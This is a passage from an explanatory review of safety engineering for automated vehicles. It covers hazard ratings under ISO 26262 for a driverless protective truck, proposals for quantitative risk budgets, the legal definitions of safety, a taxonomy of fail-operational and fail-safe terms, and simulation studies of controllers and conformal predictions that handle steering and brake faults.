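Nothing in the analysis explains the difference. With consistent ratings, the goal of displaying the correct mode would be rated B instead of A. The experts compared ratings among scenarios that shared a safety goal, but only the two display scenarios fall under this one, so that check could not have revealed the mismatch. The slip is small, and readers can find it only because the team published everything.

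Another rating depends on people following a rule. If the truck drove along the hard shoulder without a leading vehicle, it could miss the start of an acceleration lane and drift into traffic. The team rated exposure to this situation as zero, which led to a rating of QM, because the operating instructions forbid driving there without a leading vehicle.

Besides malfunctions, the team considered operators who misunderstand which mode the truck is in and sensors that work as designed but fail to recognise a lane marking, according to Graubohm and Maurer. ISO 21448 later required this kind of analysis.

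### Too many situations to list

The experts found it hard to cover everything, even for a slow truck on a hard shoulder. They had extracted the truck's functions by hand from a description in ordinary language, and they needed several rounds to remove gaps and contradictions. They doubted that this method would work for a vehicle with more functions.

Three of them, with Maurer, had already tried to automate the search for hazardous events. Their method, first presented in 2016, appears in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018). They drew a graph of the truck's skills, such as perceiving a lane, and how these depend on one another. Applying keywords such as "absent", "wrong" and "too large" to 16 functions gave 37 malfunctions. They described the surroundings just as coarsely, with conditions such as road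 width and weather either valid or invalid. A database then combined every malfunction with about 145 scenes in each of the four modes.

This produced 21,312 events. The database removed those that made no sense, such as failing to see an obstacle where there was none, and those with more than one fault. That left 1,462, of which experts judged 750 hazardous. Many were duplicates because details such as the width of the hard shoulder make no difference to how the truck accelerates.

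The method is more thorough than brainstorming, but it leaves out double faults, and Bagschik and colleagues could not prove that the list was complete. They also warned against describing scenes in too much detail. A more specific scene is rarer, so its exposure rating falls and the ASIL may fall with it. The injured person on the hard shoulder is an example.

In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) called applying the standard's instructions to driverless vehicles an open problem. They proposed starting from what an observer outside the vehicle would see. Poor lane detection, a wrong steering signal and a damaged wheel can all cause the same hazard, a car swerving into oncoming traffic. They reduced the 37 malfunctions to six deviations: acceleration, braking and a change of direction can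 each be absent when required, or improper.

These resemble the paired goals of 2016 but apply to the whole vehicle instead of each controller. "Improper" also covers a turn in the wrong direction, which the earlier goals did not clearly exclude. Pairing six deviations with the 108 scenes that Bagschik and colleagues considered relevant gives 648 combinations instead of 3,996.

The 2020 paper applies this to a city car approaching a pedestrian who has stepped out from a hidden spot and is waiting in the middle of the road. The car should slow down and pass with as much room as its lane allows. The paper lists three ways the car could hit the pedestrian: not slowing down, speeding up, or turning towards them. Sudden braking or a turn towards the roadside could hurt the passengers.

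However, because the analysis no longer starts from malfunctions, engineers have to work out afterwards which functions could cause each deviation. There are also still too many driving scenarios for experts to examine one by one, even on a single type of road. Graubohm and colleagues recommend starting with a few important scenarios and adding an exhaustive set later in development.

### Budgets instead of lists

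Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), a Swedish-led team from research and industry, argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that the approach is wrong for automated driving because nobody can show that a list of situations is complete unless the vehicle has a very limited area of operation. The protective truck operates in such an area, which is probably why its analysis was manageable.

Their more interesting objection concerns exposure. ISO 26262 treats exposure as given, but an automated vehicle partly determines which situations it encounters. Suppose a fault limits braking to 4 metres per second squared. This is dangerous for a human driver who expects stronger braking, but an automated vehicle that has detected the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap, so that it rarely needs to brake harder than that. The analysis is supposed to guide the design, but how often the vehicle meets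 a dangerous situation depends on that design, so the reasoning becomes circular. Exposure to snow, for example, also varies with place and season, while a conventional analysis fixes one value in advance.

Warg and colleagues would replace the ratings with a budget. Society and the industry first decide how often each class of consequence may occur, from a fright or a dented bumper up to a death. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as collisions with pedestrians below and above 10 km/h. For each class of consequence, the contributions of all the types must stay below the limit:

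f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < limit

Here f₁ is how often incidents of the first type lead to that consequence, and so on. In an invented example, if the limit for severe injuries were ten per billion hours and three types of incident contributed two, three and four, the total of nine would be acceptable. Each type of incident becomes a safety goal with a maximum frequency.

The goals are complete because every incident belongs to some type. The proposal also means engineers don't have to guess a controllability class. But they still have to estimate how often very rare incidents will happen, and study scenarios when they design the protection. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity shifts to the design stage. They also leave open what the limits should be, treating this as a matter for society, customers and the state of the art.

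### Who decides what is safe enough

In their handbook chapter, which they made freely available in 2025, Graubohm and Maurer base a general development model on the experience of aFAS. In this model, if engineers cannot find a workable safety concept, they reduce what the vehicle does or where it drives before anyone spends money on a prototype. Their example is the dropped overtaking manoeuvre. They add that some risk will always remain on public roads, and that developers should disclose it during design so that the public can debate how much to accept.

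In their 2025 review, Nolte and colleagues found that neither the UN regulation for level 3 systems nor the EU regulation for level 4 defines "safety" or "risk". Both regulations do accept that some risk remains, and they compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver.

German law is less consistent. One provision requires authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. No vehicle on a public road could meet that condition if it were taken literally. Another provision allows the ordinary level of risk in local traffic, and a third calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. The rules also treat compliance with ISO 26262 as enough to justify reducing the required time margin at junctions. The reviewers point out that this standard deals with electronic faults, and that a car may cut in too closely without having any such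 fault. They judged the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 the most consistent of the laws they examined, though it also lacks explicit definitions.

The standards have solved only part of the problem. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, is still current and keeps the three rating scales. Warg and colleagues and Graubohm and colleagues already had that edition when they wrote their criticisms. ISO 21448 now covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For automated driving more broadly, ISO issued a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, which recommends building safety in from the start of design. In 2025 it replaced the report with a fuller specification, ISO/TS 5083. Neither document changes how ISO 26262 rates a hazard, so engineers who apply its scale to a driverless vehicle still have to decide whose ability to avert harm they are rating.

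## Keeping control after an actuator fails

In 2016 Stolte and two colleagues required controllers to be fail-operational, but accepted fail-safe ones if engineers could prove that other actuators would compensate for a failure "in any case". Whether engineers can prove this depends on which actuators the vehicle has and how much each can do. The paper did not define "fail-operational" or "fail-safe", and in 2021 Maurer's group counted it among 22 publications on automated vehicles that used such terms without a definition.

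### What the terms mean

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021), which the group wrote with engineers from TU Darmstadt, reports that other authors had defined "fail-operational" in conflicting ways. Some required the system to keep its full function after a fault, while others required it to keep only a core function for long enough to reach a safe state. A supplier and a carmaker could therefore agree on fail-operational steering and mean different things.

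The taxonomy starts from a *fault combination*, f, the set of faults present at one time. The *operability* o(f) then has one of three values:

- 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function
- 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide the function
- −1 otherwise

The taxonomy defines a *safe state* as any state without unreasonable risk, whereas ISO 26262 limits the term to an operating mode after a failure. If the system still works, engineers compare its *available performance*, pₐ(f), with its *nominal performance*, pₙₒₘ, which is the performance they expect without faults.

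| Term | Operability | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | pₐ(f) at least pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | pₐ(f) below pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Function has ceased |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Not considered |

One example from Maurer's group is a steer-by-wire system in which two motors move the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safety mechanism cuts its torque to zero, and motor B has to steer alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the specification requires 60 newton metres of torque, but the car can still drive safely at reduced speed with 35.

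| Maximum torque of each motor | Torque left without motor A | Steering system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Nm | 60 Nm | Fail-operational |
| 40 Nm | 40 Nm | Fail-degraded |
| 30 Nm | 30 Nm | Fail-unsafe |

All three designs meet the specification while both motors work. If one of the 40 Nm motors fails, the rest of the vehicle has to adapt to the weaker steering, for instance by slowing down. If one of the 30 Nm motors fails, the car cannot steer safely. The same weak steering could be fail-safe on the slow protective truck, because the truck can stop.

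Motor A does the same thing in all three designs, but switching it off is safe only if motor B can keep the car safe. Engineers therefore can't call a component fail-safe without looking at the system around it.

### When stopping is not safe

An automated vehicle that cannot finish its trip manoeuvres into a *minimal risk condition*, usually a standstill. The draft of ISO 21448 treated this condition as a safe state, while ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues agree with ISO/TR 4804, because a minimal risk condition is only the condition that the vehicle's safety mechanisms produce, and the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. For example, a car that stops in its lane just after a blind bend may have had no better option, but the next driver could still run into it.

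The authors also apply their terms to an emergency stop system from UNICARagil, a German research project. In normal operation, the driving software also supplies an emergency path to a stopping place. If the software fails, a separate system follows that path, using its own sensors to avoid obstacles. The driving software can then be fail-unsafe while the vehicle as a whole is fail-safe. This holds only if the stopping place is safe, which the authors assume for their example. They say proving a stopping place is safe in a real area of operation needs more research.

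Each of these terms applies to a particular fault combination. To call a whole system fail-operational, engineers would have to know and cover every possible combination. MOBILE, the group's experimental car, has twelve actuators, three at each wheel. Even if each could only work or fail, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Carmakers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which would leave twelve faulty cases.

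Real actuators can also lose part of their strength or speed, so the number of possible states has no natural limit. Stolte and colleagues themselves question whether engineers can divide the faults of a complex system into discrete cases in practice. This doubt also applies to the 2016 exception, because proving something for "any case" requires defining the cases.

### Using one actuator to do another's work

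Duplicating the parts of every actuator would make them all fail-operational, but it would add cost and weight and take up space, especially in a vehicle with separate actuators at each wheel. In *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, Stolte (2021) describes functional redundancy as a possible replacement for duplicate parts, or as a second line of defence if more than one fault occurs.

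*Model Predictive Control Based Trajectory Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nolte, Rose and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a wheel whose brake has failed. The car slows less than it should, and the uneven braking pulls it to one side. The controller can slow the car with its electric drives and correct the pull by steering or by applying different torques to the left and right wheels. The planning software also has to choose trajectories that the weakened car can still follow.

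Stolte's survey covers 172 publications on controllers of this kind. Sixty-six deal with a drive or brake that delivers no torque, but only six with a locked or spinning wheel. Stolte called for more research on the limits of such controllers, because engineers need to know those limits to argue that a vehicle is safe.

The Braunschweig group had already begun to look for these limits in Stolte, Liao and colleagues (2018), *Investigating Functional Redundancies in the Context of Vehicle Automation*. Their controller uses *model predictive control*. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts the car's motion over the next second and looks for the commands with the lowest total cost, J:

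J = Σ [(y − y_ref)ᵀ Q (y − y_ref) + (u − u_ref)ᵀ R (u − u_ref)]

In this formula, y is the predicted state of the car, including its position, heading and speed, and y_ref is the state the trajectory specifies. The commands, u, set how fast each wheel's steering angle and slip change. Slip is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car over the road. The reference commands, u_ref, are zero, so the second term penalises heavy use of the actuators. The weights in Q and R set how heavily each departure from the reference values is penalised.

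If a fault reduces a wheel's steering range, the controller narrows the permitted range for that wheel in this calculation. If the wheel is stuck, the controller stops penalising its angle and treats its effect as a disturbance that the other actuators must offset.

### The tests of 2018 and 2023

Stolte and colleagues tested the controller in simulation at about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. The car had to swerve one way and then the other, hard enough to bring the tyres close to their limit. Each fault began after one second, and the controller received notice of it 0.2 seconds later. They set tolerances of 0.3 metres sideways and 10 degrees in heading, which they called arbitrary.

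| Fault | Largest sideways error | Largest heading error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 m | 2.1° |
| Rear wheel receives no torque | 0.05 m | 2.1° |
| Front wheel steers at a tenth of normal speed | 0.07 m | 4.0° |
| Front wheel steers only within 3° either way | 0.23 m | 6.4° |
| Anti-lock braking active without need at a front wheel | 0.33 m | 15.8° |
| Front wheel stuck straight ahead | 0.74 m | 6.7° |
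| Front wheel stuck at 5° | 1.41 m | 21.6° |
| Front wheel locked by its brake | 2.26 m | 27.5° |
| Front wheel stuck at 30° | 4.99 m | 43.9° |

The controller coped with weakened actuators much better than with actuators that worked against it. The vehicle stayed within both tolerances when a front wheel could still turn by 3 degrees, but not when one was stuck straight ahead. According to the paper's text, the stuck wheel violates the heading tolerance, but the paper's figures show that it violates the sideways one.

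They concluded that a faulty drive or brake could safely fall back to little or no torque, as long as the controller was notified of the fault. Steering actuators, however, had to be fail-operational. On this evidence, the 2016 exception might apply to drives and brakes but not to steering.

Even for brakes, the evidence is limited, because the car kept a roughly constant speed and never had to brake hard with a brake missing. The tests covered only one manoeuvre, with constant grip and no sensor noise, and a wheel whose steering swings freely could not yet be simulated. The planned trajectory also stayed the same after the fault, although a real vehicle could slow down.

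In *Toward Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control for Over-Actuated Automated Vehicles*, Stolte, Loba and colleagues (2023) presented a successor to the 2018 controller that could also handle burst tyres. It used a non-linear model of the car instead of approximating the car's behaviour with straight-line relationships around its current state. It worked in a simple lane change, but a demanding lane change under braking exposed limits with several faults. Stolte and colleagues concluded that how useful such a controller is in a safety concept depends strongly on which driving scenarios the vehicle can encounter.

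### Predicting the error before a manoeuvre

If the same fault is harmless in one manoeuvre and dangerous in another, the vehicle needs to identify the dangerous manoeuvres before starting them. Measuring the error during the manoeuvre may be too late, because the car is already off course. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a neural network to predict the largest sideways error, using 20,000 simulated lane changes by MOBILE under the 2023 controller.

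The network gives a range instead of a single number. To calibrate it, the researchers compare its ranges with simulation results they did not use for training. They then widen or narrow all the ranges by the same amount, so that the desired share of results, say 90%, falls inside. This method, *conformalized quantile regression*, works however the errors are distributed, but new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

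The choice of percentage can affect whether the car attempts a manoeuvre. In one example, the front right wheel could reach only 2% of its normal steering angle, and the car had 0.41 metres of free space on each side. For a moderately sharp lane change, the network calibrated to 95% predicted an error of at most 0.24 metres, so the car could go ahead. The network calibrated to 99% predicted an error of up to 0.53 metres, so the car would have to reject the lane change, even though the simulated error was only 0.19 metres.

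The less strict setting, however, can underestimate the error. With the same fault and a very gentle lane change, the 95% network predicted an error of at most 0.03 metres, but the simulated error was 0.10 metres, which still left the car plenty of room.

### Calibrating for bends

A network can reach 90% overall and still do worse in difficult conditions. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, including Maurer, address this problem in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026). They combined 222 stretches of Braunschweig's inner ring road with 15 manoeuvres and 10 actuator conditions, one of them fault-free, for 33,300 simulated runs. The car changed lanes or followed its lane at 30 to 50 km/h.

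They stopped a run when the sideways error reached 0.675 metres. MOBILE is 1.96 metres wide, so this is the space on each side when it is centred in an average lane of 3.31 metres. They used 4,000 runs for calibration, another 4,000 for testing and the rest for training.

The researchers then split the runs into two groups by the road's sharpest curvature, using a threshold of 0.003 per metre, equivalent to a bend with a radius of about 333 metres. They calibrated one version of the network on all runs together and another separately for each group, both with a target of 90%.

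| Calibration | All test runs | Gentler curves | Sharper curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs together | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separately by group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With ordinary calibration, about 15% of the results on sharper curves fell outside the predicted range, a shortfall that was not visible in the overall figure. Separate calibration corrected this by allowing narrower ranges on gentle roads and wider ones on bends. The percentages also count cases where the car stayed closer to its path than predicted, so not every result outside the range is dangerous.

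In one of the researchers' statistical tests, uneven prediction errors were most strongly linked to whether at least two actuator values had fallen to a tenth of normal or less. The researchers chose curvature instead because it gave the best results in training, and they report coverage by curvature but not by fault severity. The 90% figure may therefore not hold for badly damaged vehicles, where the prediction matters most.

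### Choosing a manoeuvre with damaged steering

Reuter and colleagues show how a vehicle could use the predictions when a parked car blocks its lane. MOBILE is travelling at 50 km/h on a straight road and can either change lanes or stop. In the heavily degraded case, all four wheels have impaired steering. The front right wheel reaches only 15% of its normal angle and turns at 2% of its normal speed. The vehicle considers five lane changes with different limits on sideways acceleration:

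| Acceleration limit | Predicted maximum, no fault | Predicted maximum, damaged | Simulated error, damaged | Decision when damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.23 m | 0.45 m | 0.26 m | Allow |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.25 m | 0.49 m | 0.29 m | Allow |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.28 m | 0.49 m | 0.32 m | Allow |
| 4.0 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.35 m | Allow |
| 4.5 m/s² | 0.32 m | 0.87 m | 0.675 m (cutoff) | Reject |

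The vehicle rejects the sharpest lane change because the predicted error of 0.87 metres exceeds the cutoff of 0.675. The simulation supports this decision, since the error jumps from 0.35 metres at an acceleration of 4.0 metres per second squared to the cutoff at 4.5. The researchers did not record errors above the cutoff, so the actual error may have been larger.

The vehicle loses little by rejecting this option, because it can use a gentler lane change unless the obstacle is very close. In an idealised lane change, the car accelerates sideways at the limit for half the time and slows its sideways motion for the other half. At 50 km/h in this lane, that takes about 24 metres at the highest limit, 26 at the next and 33 at the lowest.

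If the car has to reject every lane change, it stops in its lane. The network predicts only sideways error, not whether damaged brakes will stop the car in time. Under the taxonomy, a car standing in its lane may also not be in a safe state.

### Does this satisfy the 2016 condition?

The heavily degraded example does not meet the condition as Stolte and colleagues wrote it in 2016, and is fail-degraded at best. At 4.5 metres per second squared, the other actuators do not compensate for the damaged steering, and the vehicle avoids danger only by choosing a different manoeuvre.

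Engineers could relax the condition and require compensation only in the manoeuvres to which the vehicle restricts itself after the failure. They would then have to show that the vehicle always has at least one acceptable manoeuvre. Schubert and colleagues could not rule out situations in which no manoeuvre is acceptable. They note that the predictions can inform the vehicle's decision in such a situation but cannot resolve the situation.

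The predictions would also have to be reliable enough. With a 90% target, about one result in ten is expected to fall outside the predicted range, and that rate applies only to cases like those in the data. The data may not include some important faults. Schubert and colleagues represented a failed actuator by setting its value to zero, and both studies describe each actuator by the largest value it can still reach, as a share of the normal maximum. A wheel stuck at 5 degrees, with a normal maximum of 30, would therefore get the same score as one that can move freely by 5 degrees either way. The 2018 tests suggest that the stuck wheel is far more dangerous.

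All the data also come from simulation. Reuter and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the network's reliability on the road without tests on real vehicles, which they name as the next step. A vehicle could use such predictions to choose the gentler of two lane changes, but the predictions would not justify building its steering without a backup.
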